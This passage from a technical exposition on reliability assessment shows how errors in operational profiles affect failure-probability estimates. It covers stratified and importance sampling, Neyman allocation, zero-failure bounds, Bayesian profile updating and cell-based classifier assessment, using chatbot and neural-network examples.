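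$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat Q) \approx \frac{\sum_k p_k q_k^2 - Q^2}{M} + \sum_k \frac{p_k^2\, q_k(1-q_k)}{N_k}$$

This leaves out a small term for errors that occur together in a weight and a failure rate. Tom Adams (1996) counted both sources of error in *Total variance approach to software reliability estimation*, deriving confidence intervals that allow for an uncertain profile, unlike the standard intervals of the time.

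### More tests or better usage data?

Comparing the two terms shows where to spend money. For the phone company, the standard deviations in percentage points are:

| Logged conversations | Charge tests | Refund tests | From the log | From the tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
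| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

With only 500 tests of each kind, a log ten times as long makes almost no difference. Most of the uncertainty comes from charge questions, because they make up 95% of use and 500 tests can't measure a 1% failure rate very precisely. The company should therefore run more of those tests. In the third row, the log is the larger source of uncertainty. Even an unlimited number of tests would leave a standard deviation of 0.13 points, so the company would then do better to spend its money on a longer log, especially as logged conversations probably cost less than tests.

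The formula assumes that the logged demands are independent. If the same few customers appear repeatedly, $M$ should be the effective sample size instead of the number of conversations.

The formula also covers only chance errors. If the log comes from the wrong month or the wrong customers, the weights will be wrong, and neither a longer log of the same kind nor more tests will reduce that error. The phone company's uncorrected classifier adds about 0.45 points to $\hat Q$ whether it sorts a thousand conversations or a million. Correcting such errors requires a different kind of usage data, such as hand-labelled conversations or a sample from the right customers. An assessor who can't get such data should show how $Q$ changes over the range of plausible weights.

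More tests also help when use may shift towards something the assessor has hardly tested, and they help most in the code that has run least. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) gives the example of a small program with a branch that runs in 1% of tests but 50% of real use. This difference makes the worst-case limit on the failure rate about 17 times as high.

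### Studies of conventional software

Researchers were already studying the effect of wrong profiles in the 1990s, mostly with *reliability-growth models*. These models predict a program's future failures from the pattern of failures that testers have found and fixed so far. In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors in Operational Profile*, Chen, Mathur and Rego used a tool that generated random artificial programs and introduced errors into the programs' profiles. They tried four growth models and found that the error in the reliability estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile.

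Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They applied several growth models to a software system whose faults they knew, so they could compare each prediction with the true reliability. Across various profiles, they found that errors in the profile did not greatly affect the predictions, although the effect depended on the accuracy of the testing.

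The two studies used different programs, so their results may not conflict. Neither result carries over directly to the weighted sum, because the sum's error is always proportional to the errors in the weights. In a growth model, a wrong profile also changes which faults the testers find and fix, and so changes the failure rates. The importance of testing is still consistent with the upper limit above. Good testing should remove the worst weaknesses first, which narrows the gap between the highest and lowest failure rates, so errors in the weights change the result less.

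Later researchers described use as a series of steps from one part of a program to another, with a probability for each step. Weyns and Runeson (2007), in *Sensitivity of Software System Reliability to Usage Profile Changes*, calculated what happens when one step becomes slightly more likely and another step from the same place becomes less likely by the same amount $d$. The change in reliability is approximately

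$$d \times v \times (s_a - s_b)$$

where $v$ is the average number of visits to that place during a run, and $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the chances of eventual success after each step. With one visit, this is the error formula for two subdomains. With more visits, the same error counts several times.

Their example program has twelve states, takes about 67 steps per run and succeeds in 98.99% of runs. They changed the step probabilities at random and compared the predicted effect with 500 simulations:

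- For independent changes with a standard deviation of 0.005, the predicted standard deviation of the reliability was 0.022 percentage points, which matched the simulations well.
- For changes of 10% relative to each probability, the prediction was 0.039 points.
- When the 10% changes also applied to the steps that end a run in success or failure, it rose to 0.12 points, about 12% of the program's failure probability.

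When the standard deviation in the first of these tests was doubled to 0.01, about a tenth of the simulations were outliers, with much larger changes than the formula predicted. Unlike the exact formula for the weighted sum, this formula is an approximation for small errors.

Random errors also can't make an impossible step less likely. In a version of the simulation with this constraint, Weyns (2008), in *Dependability of IT Systems in Emergency Situations*, found almost the same spread, but the changes tended to lower the reliability. Similarly, a subdomain to which the assessor gives no operational weight can only be more common than assumed. If such subdomains tend to be hard, the estimate of $Q$ will tend to be too low.

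Weyns was interested in emergencies, when use changes suddenly and the system may change as well. A storm can damage the telephone network just as more people make emergency calls. For the billing chatbot, an outage might lead to many refund disputes and also cut off its access to the account database. The failure rates would rise along with the weight of the hardest subdomain, so correcting the weights alone would not be enough to correct the estimate.

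### How much of the uncertainty comes from use

In *Software Reliability Estimation under Uncertainty* (2004), Goševa-Popstojanova and Kamavaram measured how much of the variance in a reliability estimate came from uncertainty about use, and how much from uncertainty about each component's reliability. Their main case was a European Space Agency program of almost 10,000 lines of code. They also analysed a hypothetical variant of the program with a loop, and a ten-component example from the literature. Earlier researchers had made two faulty versions of the Space Agency program by putting back real faults that had been corrected.

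| Program | Share of variance from use |
|---|---|
| Space agency, version A | 8.7% |
| Space agency, version B | 17.9% |
| With a loop that the program repeats 25% of the time | 15.3% |
| With a loop that the program repeats 75% of the time | 44.9% |
| Ten components | 4.5% |

Version A shows why gaps matter more than the uncertainty of the weights. After component 1, the program either finishes or moves on to component 2, after which it either finishes or moves on to component 3. The two probabilities of moving on are about equally uncertain, with standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.16. But component 2 fails 17% of the time and component 3 only 0.05%, so almost all of the 8.7% comes from the step to component 2.

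The loop increases the share because each repetition gives the same components another chance to fail. If an AI agent repeats a step until it gets an acceptable result, misjudging how often it repeats the step may have a similar effect.

The share of uncertainty that comes from use depends on how uncertain the component reliabilities are, so the table doesn't show that use is usually a minor source. The reliabilities in the ten-component example are extremely uncertain, and one component has a mean reliability of 98% with a standard deviation of 11 points. Proper testing of that component would make its standard deviation much smaller, and use would account for a larger share of the remaining uncertainty. The phone company's figures show the same pattern, as the log's share of the variance rose from 8% to 57% after extra testing.

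### Attackers who choose the demands

An attacker can deliberately put all the weight on the weakest subdomain by making only requests that belong to it. Even if those requests are ordinary ones for that subdomain, the failure rate rises from $Q$ to the largest $q_k$. For the phone company's chatbot, it rises from 2% to 20%, and for the chatbot with the rare subdomain, from 0.13% to 30%. A low average failure rate therefore offers very little protection against such an attacker.

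The largest $q_k$ is an upper limit for any mix of ordinary requests, but not for an attacker who also chooses inputs within the subdomain, because each $q_k$ is an average. If the chatbot fails on 20% of refund disputes because it always fails on those that involve two currencies, an attacker who discovers this can make it fail every time. The attacker can also try requests that belong to no tested subdomain, or repeat a request until it fails. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in ten attempts is 89%.

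An assessor could add a subdomain for attacks, with its own weight and failure rate. The weighted sum would still be correct, but both numbers would be hard to estimate and would change quickly, since people who find an attack that works will use it again and tell others. The average would also hide the damage, because if one conversation in 10,000 is an attack that always extracts another customer's details, it adds only 0.01 percentage points to $Q$.

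Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that security work normally starts from an explicit *threat model*, a description of who might attack and what they can do. Zhao accepts that reliability evidence can support a security argument, but only alongside a separate analysis of threats. For the phone company, that analysis might start with someone who knows a customer's name and number, wants the customer's home address, and can open any number of conversations.

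## What can be claimed when the tests and real use have different mixes?

A developer that sells the same chatbot to a phone company and a travel agency can't match both customers' mixes of questions with one set of tests. Suppose the chatbot fails 5 of 500 tests on charge questions and 100 of 500 on refund disputes. If the developer knows each customer's operational weights, meaning the share of each kind of question in that customer's use, it can still use the same 1,000 results to estimate the chatbot's failure probability for both.

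### Reweighting the failures

Let $N_k$ be the number of tests in subdomain $k$ and $f_k$ the number that fail. The *stratified estimator* puts the measured failure rates into the weighted sum:

$$\hat Q = \sum_k p_k \frac{f_k}{N_k}$$

("Stratum" is the statisticians' word for a subdomain.) This gives 1.95% for the phone company and 14.3% for the travel agency. The estimator is *unbiased*, which means that its average over many repetitions of the tests would equal $Q$. For this, every subdomain that arises in use needs at least one test, and the tests within each subdomain must be representative. The way the developer divides the tests among the subdomains doesn't affect the average, only the precision. If the weights are exact, only the tests' part of the earlier variance formula remains:

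$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat Q) = \sum_k \frac{p_k^2\, q_k(1-q_k)}{N_k}$$

The standard deviation is again 0.43 percentage points for the phone company, and it is 1.26 for the travel agency.

An obvious way to divide $N$ tests is in proportion to use, with $N_k = p_k N$. This is at least as precise as drawing $N$ demands at random from real use, because a random sample may happen to contain too many refund disputes or too few. But it ignores the fact that some outcomes are more predictable than others. One more test in subdomain $k$ lowers the variance by about $p_k^2 q_k(1-q_k)/N_k^2$. As long as this reduction is larger in one subdomain than in another, the developer gains by moving tests there. At the best division the reductions are all equal, so

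$$N_k \propto p_k \sqrt{q_k(1-q_k)}$$

The square root is the standard deviation of a single test outcome in the subdomain. Statisticians call this rule *Neyman allocation*, after Jerzy Neyman, who published on it in 1934. For the phone company and 1,000 tests, the options compare as follows:

| Division | Charge tests | Refund tests | Standard deviation of $\hat Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from real use | about 950 | about 50 | 0.44 points |
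| Equal | 500 | 500 | 0.43 points |
| In proportion to use | 950 | 50 | 0.42 points |
| Neyman | 825 | 175 | 0.36 points |

Neyman allocation needs about a quarter fewer tests than proportional allocation for the same precision. However, the best division for one customer may be poor for another. The phone company's division of 825 and 175 tests would give the travel agency a standard deviation of 2.1 points, compared with 1.0 for the agency's own best division of 96 and 904.

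However, the rule uses the failure rates that the tests are supposed to measure. A small pilot can supply rough values, but 20 pilot tests on charge questions have an 82% chance of showing no failures. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the rule would assign no further tests to the subdomain that needs most of them. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes an algorithm that learns the standard deviations during testing. Before each test, it draws a plausible value for each standard deviation from a probability distribution updated with the results so far, then uses these values to choose a subdomain. A subdomain with no failures in its early tests can therefore still be chosen later.

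Neyman allocation is also designed for estimating $Q$, which may not be what the developer wants. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) considers a developer who checks outputs one at a time until the evidence is strong enough to decide about an update. The test works like a series of bets, and the possibility of a rare bad result limits how much the developer can safely stake. In one example, a developer using Neyman allocation would check one prompt about a sixth as often as another, although the first prompt limits the bet about eleven times as much.

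### Importance sampling

An assessor can also reweight each test separately. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of demand $x$ in real use, $T(x)$ its probability in the tests, and $z_i$ equal 1 if test $i$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. The *importance sampling* estimate is

$$\hat Q = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N z_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{T(x_i)}$$

A failure counts for less if the tests contain that kind of demand more often than real use does. In the developer's tests, a failed refund dispute counts as 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 failures for the phone company, and a failed charge question counts as 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The estimate is (100 × 0.1 + 5 × 1.9)/1,000, which is again 1.95%.

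By weighting the results, the assessor can concentrate on demands that the system is likely to fail and still get an unbiased estimate. In theory, the best test distribution is proportional to $P(x)$ times the chance that the system fails on $x$. Nobody knows this distribution in advance, but a rough approximation can save many tests.

The estimate is unbiased only if $T(x)$ is above zero wherever failures can occur in use. If the tests never include roaming questions, failures on those questions can't enter the sum, which has the same effect as assuming the system answers them all correctly.

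Having very few tests of one kind is almost as bad as having none. Suppose roaming questions make up 5% of use but only 0.1% of the tests, and the chatbot fails on half of them. They should add 2.5 percentage points to the estimate. In 1,000 tests, though, there is a 61% chance that no roaming test fails, and then they add nothing. Each roaming test that fails has a weight of 50 and adds 5 points. The estimate is right on average, but the roaming part is always wrong by at least 2.5 points.

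A common precaution, *defensive sampling*, is to draw a share $\lambda$ of the tests from real use. No failure can then have a weight above $1/\lambda$, which is 10 if a tenth of the tests come from real use.

### Sampling methods for neural networks

Labelling is usually the most laborious part of testing an image classifier, since a person has to say what each picture shows. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, wanted a small set of labelled images that could be used both to estimate accuracy and to find many mistakes to learn from. Their method, DeepEST, starts with a large set of unlabelled images from real use. It selects four fifths of its sample, on average, using signs that the network is likely to misclassify an image, such as low confidence or the image's distance from the training data. It selects the rest at random so that any image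 can be included.

After each pick, DeepEST estimates the total number of failures in the set as the number already found plus $y/q$. Here $y$ is 1 if the system fails on the new image and 0 otherwise, and $q$ was the probability of picking that image. The final estimate is an average of the estimates from all the picks.

Guerriero and colleagues tested DeepEST on five combinations of network and dataset, with 30 runs of 200 images for each. They report that it found 5 to 30 times as many mistakes as existing methods, but their detailed results vary more widely. On handwritten digits, where the networks were about 99% accurate, the version guided by confidence found over 23 times as many mistakes as random sampling, but on the hardest dataset it found only 2.3 times as many.

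The same version had a larger squared error than random sampling in all five cases, up to seven times as large. Failures on images that looked safe are probably the reason, because one of these can count up to five times as much as under random sampling. A version that combines confidence with distance did better. Its squared error ranged from a seventeenth of random sampling's to about twice as much, and was smaller in three of the five cases. (With 30 runs, the smaller differences could be chance.)

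*DeepSample* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers, compared eight sampling methods on eleven networks. Stratified sampling was the most dependable method for precise estimates. It sorts images into ten classes by a clue such as confidence, then divides the tests among them using a version of Neyman's rule that replaces the unknown spread of the outcomes with the spread of the clue. It ranked in the top three in 22 of 24 comparisons of precision, while plain random sampling did so in 12 and DeepEST in none.

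One method, which first picks a class with unequal probability and then an image within it, sometimes gave very inaccurate estimates. This happened when a network failed on images about which it was confident. The clearest benefit of sampling some images more often than others was that it found more failures. On handwritten digits, favouring images on which the network had low confidence found about 70 failures in 200 tests, against 15 for uniform random sampling, with similar precision.

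*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) showed that a *surrogate model* can guide the choice of tests, even if it is smaller than the model under test and isn't retrained as results come in. But when *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted this approach from classification to free-form answers, it did no better than random sampling. The surrogate was often confident on questions that were hard for the larger model, so the few such questions in the sample had enormous weights.

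Liu and colleagues therefore went back to strata. Their surrogate answers each question ten times, and they sort the questions into five classes by how much the answers differ in meaning. Within a class, every test counts equally. On a test of academic knowledge, they compared the average squared error of several divisions with that of random sampling:

| Division among the five classes | Squared error relative to random sampling |
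|---|---|
| Equal | 90.9% |
| In proportion to size | 91.4% |
| Based on the surrogate | 83.7% |
| Neyman, with the true standard deviations | 82.8% |

Across four benchmarks, the surrogate-based division saved 15% to 28% of the labels. That helps when experts do the labelling, but most of the labels are still needed. The division also stays fairly close to proportional, because it adds a constant of 0.75 to an estimated standard deviation that can't exceed 0.5, so it never tests one class more than 1.67 times as heavily as another. Some of the differences are due to chance, since with 100 labels the surrogate-based division beat the theoretical optimum by five points.

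The number of tests needed can fall much further when failures are rare and concentrated. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school maths problems by changing the names and numbers, and tested three small models on them, all old by late 2026. Most failures on a problem often came from a single value. For example, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on one problem involved the fraction 2/7. Their algorithm finds such values by repeatedly shifting its sampling towards inputs the model has failed on, then estimates the failure rate using importance sampling with a defensive share.

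In the best case, the algorithm needed 156 times fewer tests than uniform sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. That was for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, with a majority vote over 16 answers. With a vote over four answers on the same problem, it needed almost as many tests as uniform sampling, because random slips made up more of the failures. Across all 17 pairs of model and problem with the largest votes, the median reduction was a factor of about 4.6. Kim and colleagues note that the method helps little when failures are spread out. They also treat every version of a problem as equally likely, so their failure rates are not estimates of $Q$ for any real users. The formula would work for a real profile only if the assessor knew how much more or less common each test is in real use.

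*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a given request leads to a harmful answer. It applies importance sampling to the model's random choice of words instead of to its inputs. For most requests in a benchmark of harmful prompts, 1,000 importance samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones.

### A bound for tests without failures

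When every test succeeds, the stratified estimate of the failure probability and its estimated variance are both zero, which would amount to claiming that the system is perfect. The confidence bound for a single class avoids this, but it applies to several subdomains only if the tests have the same mix as real use. Bishop and Povyakalo derived a bound for any mix.

If the failure rates are $q_1, q_2, \dots$, the chance that all the tests succeed is $\prod_k (1-q_k)^{N_k}$. The assessor rules out every combination of failure rates for which this chance is below $\alpha$. The bound is the largest value of $\sum_k p_k q_k$ among the combinations that remain.

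Because $1-q$ is never greater than $e^{-q}$, every remaining combination also satisfies

$$\sum_k N_k q_k \le \ln\frac1\alpha$$

This condition is simpler and slightly looser, so using it can only make the bound more cautious. Now let $\Delta_k = p_k q_k$ be the amount that subdomain $k$ adds to $Q$. The condition becomes

$$\sum_k \frac{N_k}{p_k}\,\Delta_k \le \ln\frac1\alpha, \qquad 0 \le \Delta_k \le p_k$$

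and the task is to make the sum of the $\Delta_k$ as large as possible. It is like spending a fixed budget of $\ln(1/\alpha)$, which is about 3 at 95% confidence. Each unit of failure probability costs $N_k/p_k$ in subdomain $k$, and no more than $p_k$ is for sale there. The way to buy the most is to start with the cheapest subdomain, the one with the fewest tests for its weight, and to move on to the next only when the first has sold out. Bishop and Povyakalo describe this as filling bins.

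If the cheapest subdomain has at least $\ln(1/\alpha)$ tests (three at 95% confidence, five at 99%), the whole budget goes there. The result is

$$Q \le \max_k\left(\frac{p_k}{N_k}\right)\ln\frac1\alpha$$

With fewer tests than that, the formula still gives a valid bound, but one that is higher than necessary.

Let $\pi_k = N_k/N$ be the share of the tests in subdomain $k$. The bound can then be written as

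$$Q \le S\,\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N}, \qquad S = \max_k \frac{p_k}{\pi_k}$$

The scale factor $S$ is 1 if the tests match real use and larger otherwise. A mismatch has the same effect as dividing the number of tests by $S$. Suppose a much better chatbot passes 500 tests on charge questions and 500 on refund disputes. Charge questions are 95% of the phone company's real use but 50% of the tests, so $S$ is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and the 95% bound is 0.57% instead of 0.30%. The 1,000 tests give the same bound as 526 that match real use, which would be 500 charge questions and 26 refund disputes. The other 474 refund tests don't lower this bound.

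### An example with 3,000 tests

Bishop and Povyakalo's example has five classes of demand and 3,000 tests, all successful. At first the assessor believes that the test mix matches real use. In fact, class 3 is much more common than expected and class 5 is less common:

| Class | Tests | Share of tests | Share of real demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
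| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% |

If the mixes matched, the 95% bound would be 0.001. With the real mix, $S$ is 10.2/0.2 = 51, and the formula gives 0.051. An exact calculation, without the approximation $e^{-q}$, gives 0.040, because six successful tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% at this confidence level, and 39% of 10.2% is 4.0%. The system may well be as good as the assessor thought, but the nearly 3,000 tests on the other classes provide no evidence about class 3.

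Adding 300 tests to class 3 corrects for this particular change in use. The class's number of tests is again in line with its share of real demands, and the bound returns to 0.001. But if the assessor knows only that *some* class may be up to ten percentage points more common than expected, the worst case is now class 1, whose weight could rise from 7.8% to 17.8%, raising the bound to about 0.0023. (Bishop and Povyakalo's table has 0.0022, but their formula and the rest of their text give 0.0023.) Adding 300 tests to every class, 1,500 in all, keeps the bound at 0.001 whichever class gains the ten points.

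Protecting against smaller unexpected differences between the test mix and real use takes few extra tests. Bishop and Povyakalo suggest running at least five tests for every rare class, which adds at most 250 tests for 50 such classes. In a campaign of 4,600 tests, five are enough for a class that makes up about 0.1% of use.

An assessor who knows nothing about the mix can still make a claim by giving every subdomain enough tests to meet the target on its own. Showing with 95% confidence that $Q$ is below 1% takes about 300 successful tests per subdomain. For the two-subdomain chatbot, 600 tests would therefore support the same claim for the phone company, the travel agency and any other customer, whereas 300 would be enough if the mix were known.

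An earlier formula by Wolfgang Ehrenberger, $\ln(1/\alpha)\sum_k p_k^2/N_k$, gives a much lower figure than Bishop and Povyakalo's, 0.006 in the example, but it isn't a true bound. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.002, apparently because they left out the factor $\ln(1/\alpha)$.) Suppose the system fails on 10% of demands in class 3 and never elsewhere. Then $Q$ is 0.010, well above 0.006, but there is a 53% chance that all six tests in class 3 succeed, so the supposed 95% bound would be wrong more than half the time.

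### Subdomains without tests

If a subdomain has no tests, its price $N_k/p_k$ is zero. The worst case therefore includes all of it at no cost, and the whole budget is left for the other subdomains. If the untested subdomains have a total weight of $u$, then

$$Q \le u + \max_{\text{tested } k}\left(\frac{p_k}{N_k}\right)\ln\frac1\alpha$$

If the untested roaming questions make up 5% of use, and the system has passed 1,000 tests on everything else, mixed in proportion to use, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is 5.3%. Passing a million more tests of the same kind would lower the bound only to 5.0%, whereas passing ten tests on roaming questions would lower it to 1.3%.

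The chatbot does very well on questions similar to the roaming ones, but the test results alone give no reason to expect similar performance on roaming questions. Without such a reason, an assessor has to assume that the chatbot fails on all of them. An assessor who has one can express it as a prior.

### A Bayesian treatment of an uncertain mix

The bound requires known weights, or at least known limits on them. *Reliability assessment of service-based software under operational profile uncertainty* (Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo, 2020) instead treats the profile as uncertain and uses two-stage Bayesian inference. The method requires information about how the possible inputs divide into classes. It is meant for web services, programs that other programs call over the internet. Different callers may use the same service very differently, and the provider may not know beforehand who will call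 it.

A simplified calculation with the five classes above shows how evidence about use can change a claim without new tests. Suppose the assessor considers all failure rates equally likely in each class before testing. After $N_k$ successful tests, the expected failure rate is $1/(N_k+2)$, or 12.5% for class 3. The assessor also thinks class 3 is equally likely to make up 0.2% or 10.2% of use, with class 5 making up the difference. The expected value of $Q$ is 0.16% in the first case and 1.40% in the second, so it is 0.78% overall.

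If none of the first 50 demands in service belongs to class 3, the lower weight becomes almost certain, and the expected $Q$ falls to 0.16%. If five do, the expected $Q$ rises to 1.40%. The expected $Q$ is an average over the assessor's beliefs, so it isn't comparable with the 95% bound of 4.0%.

Pietrantuono and colleagues apply their method to constructed examples and to a case study of real web services. They discuss the practical problems that arise when the profile in use differs from the one in the tests or keeps changing. In the simplified calculation, the assessor can keep the test results and update only the weights as new demands arrive. But if the mix keeps changing, old demands predict the next one poorly. The assessor then has to decide how quickly to discount them, and a wrong choice makes the claim either slow to react or too sensitive to chance.

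### What each method assumes

| Method | Knowledge of use | Test results | Untested subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified estimator | Exact weights | Enough failures to judge the precision | No estimate possible |
| Importance sampling | How common each test is in use, compared with the tests | Enough failures to judge the precision | Counts as if it never fails |
| Bishop and Povyakalo's bound | Exact weights, or upper limits on them | No failures | Adds its whole weight |
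| Two-stage Bayesian method | Beliefs about the weights, which usage data can update | Successes and failures | Adds an amount that depends on the prior |

With the uniform prior from the simplified calculation, an untested subdomain adds half its weight to the estimated failure probability. All four methods assume that the tests within each subdomain represent real use and that test outcomes are independent, apart from DeepEST's adaptive choice of the next test.

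Few language models would answer thousands of ordinary requests without a mistake, so Bishop and Povyakalo's bound is most useful for their rare, serious failures. The chatbot's developer could use the stratified estimator for wrong answers, and the bound for disclosures of private details if the tests produced none. If the tests produced even one disclosure, the developer would have to fix the cause and run the whole series again before using the bound.

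## What if failure rates vary widely inside a subdomain?

A subdomain's failure rate is an average over demands that can be very different. Suppose three quarters of refund disputes are simple and the chatbot fails on 5% of them, while the other quarter involve two currencies and it fails on 65% of those. Its overall failure rate on refund disputes is 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.65, or 20%.

This mixture doesn't bias the estimate as long as the tests are a random sample of the disputes in real use. The estimate becomes inaccurate when the mix inside the subdomain changes. For example, at an airline where 60% of disputes involve two currencies, the chatbot would fail on 41% of all disputes. Reweighting can reveal this only if the assessor splits refund disputes into two subdomains, according to whether they involve two currencies.

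### Large subdomains and small ones

Splitting can also make the estimate more precise. Let $w_j$ be the share of disputes in part $j$ and $q_j$ the failure rate there. The variance of a single test outcome then has two pieces:

$$q(1-q) = \sum_j w_j\, q_j(1-q_j) + \sum_j w_j\,(q_j-q)^2$$

For the refund disputes this is 0.16 = 0.0925 + 0.0675. If the assessor knows the shares and tests the parts in proportion to them, only the first term affects the precision, so 578 tests give the same precision as 1,000 drawn at random from the whole subdomain. *Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026), a paper on the design of small neural networks, proves that splitting further never reduces precision as long as the tests can still be divided in proportion to the shares.

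If the shares come from a log, the second piece remains as part of the log's sampling error, where the assessor divides it by the number of logged disputes instead of the number of tests. Splitting therefore improves precision only if there are more logged disputes than tests, which is usually the case.

Adding more classes soon brings smaller gains. In a simulation in *Maximum-Variance-Reduction Stratification for Improved Subsampling* (2026), going from one class to ten made the estimates much more precise, but going from ten to fifty added little. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) recommends many classes for testing image models, but warns that the gains are limited when the feature used for sorting predicts errors poorly.

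Very small subdomains have too few tests. If 1,000 successful tests cover 200 subdomains equally, each has five, and five successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence. The overall estimate may still be precise, but the assessor knows almost nothing about any one subdomain, so they can't tell how a change in use would affect the overall failure rate.

Prior beliefs also start to dominate the estimate. With a uniform prior for each subdomain, five successes give an expected failure rate of 1/7, so the expected $Q$ is 14%. Without the split, the same 1,000 successes give an expected $Q$ of 0.1%.

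Repeating a test doesn't solve the problem. *More Agents, More Reliable?* tested three models on nine chemicals, ten times each. On the seven chemicals with several hazard statements, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 7 of 69 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would be about 4% to 20%. But all seven failures were on the same chemical. Counting each chemical once, one failure in seven gives an interval of 0.4% to 58%. The paper puts the effective sample size of the whole experiment between 9 and 267.

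The assessor can use the failures so far to decide how to split a subdomain. If most failed disputes involve two currencies, the assessor should probably separate those disputes from the rest. The assessor then needs fresh tests to estimate the new failure rates, because a split based on past failures tends to exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

### Dividing a classifier's inputs into cells

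*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses extremely small subdomains. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to robots. Both papers estimate the *probability of misclassification per input*, which is $Q$ when each demand is one input to a classifier.

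Their main example comes from a competition by the railway company Siemens Mobility. A neural network has to sort points in a square into two classes, which might stand for red and green traffic lights. The assessor must put an upper bound on the probability that it gets the next point wrong. The method has four steps:

1. *Divide the inputs into cells.* Each cell should be so small that everything in it belongs to one class. The authors measured the smallest distance between points of different classes, about 0.004 of the square's side, and chose cells just below that size. This gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
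2. *Estimate each cell's weight.* Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump over every data point and adds up the bumps. The height at the centre of cell $i$, times the cell's area, estimates its operational weight $p_i$. Refitting the curve to random resamples of the data shows how uncertain the weight is. This step needs no labels.
3. *Estimate the share $q_i$ of each cell that the network misclassifies.* The assessor draws random points from the cell and counts the errors. If the cell contains data, their label is the right answer. If it is empty, the network's own majority verdict serves as the right answer. A cell with data from both classes counts as a complete failure.
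4. *Combine the cells.* The estimate is the usual weighted sum, but with uncertain weights:

$$E[Q] = \sum_i E[p_i]\,E[q_i]$$

$$\operatorname{Var}(Q) = \sum_i \Big( E[q_i]^2\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + E[p_i]^2\operatorname{Var}(q_i) + \operatorname{Var}(p_i)\operatorname{Var}(q_i) \Big)$$

The first term of the variance comes from uncertainty in the weights. It is zero in a cell without errors and largest in cells where the network often fails. The second term comes from the limited number of points tested in each cell, and the third from both uncertainties together. If $Q$ is roughly normally distributed, the 97.5% upper bound is $E[Q] + 1.96\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}$.

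The variance formula treats all the $p_i$ and $q_i$ as independent, which the paper acknowledges is hard to justify. The bumps in the Siemens example have a width setting of 0.2, or fifty cells, so the weights of neighbouring cells rise and fall together. If 100 neighbouring cells move together, the standard deviation of their total weight is 100 times that of one cell, not ten times as the formula assumes.

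### Results on points in a square

The authors applied the method to the Siemens data and to two artificial datasets, one sparse and one dense:

| Data | Error on test data | Average over cells, equal weights | Estimated $Q$ | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

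Weighting matters most in the Siemens example because the network's errors lie near the middle of the square, where points are most common.

The upper bounds are suspiciously close to the estimates. For the Siemens data, the published variance is 0.000004, which gives a bound of 0.88% by the paper's formula. The published bound of 0.490% is right only if 0.000004 is actually the standard deviation.

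The estimates are also hard to reconcile with the test errors. The method assumes that the data are a random sample of real use, so the error on test data should also estimate $Q$. But that error is nearly four times the method's estimate for the Siemens data and almost ten times for the sparse data. The paper attributes the gap to the robustness of the networks. A more likely explanation is that, in empty cells, the method checks each network against its own predictions, so a network that is consistently wrong appears to make no errors. That would fit the table, where the gap is widest for sparse data and narrowest for dense data.

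### Why images need a different method

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. Each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values. Splitting the range of each value in two would give $2^{3072}$ cells, a number with 925 digits. Almost all of them would contain only noise, and no dataset could fill more than a tiny fraction of them.

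The researchers therefore trained a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and turns those numbers back into a similar image. They used eight numbers per image for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and sixteen for CIFAR-10, then estimated the operational profile in this smaller space. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues divided the smaller space into cells and tested only those with the highest weights. They suggested testing until the cells cover, say, 99% of use, and assuming the worst or an average failure rate for the rest.

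Dong and colleagues dropped the complete division. They placed a small region around each image in the dataset, containing every version in which no pixel value differs by more than a set amount. From these regions they drew $k$ at random, measured the misclassified share $\hat q_i$ of each, and weighted it by the estimated density $w_i$:

$$E[Q] = \frac{\sum_i w_i \hat q_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(Q) = \frac{1}{k-1}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i \hat q_i^2}{\sum_i w_i} - E[Q]^2\right)$$

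This variance covers only the choice of regions. It assumes the weights are exact, so it omits the uncertainty about use that the first formula was meant to include.

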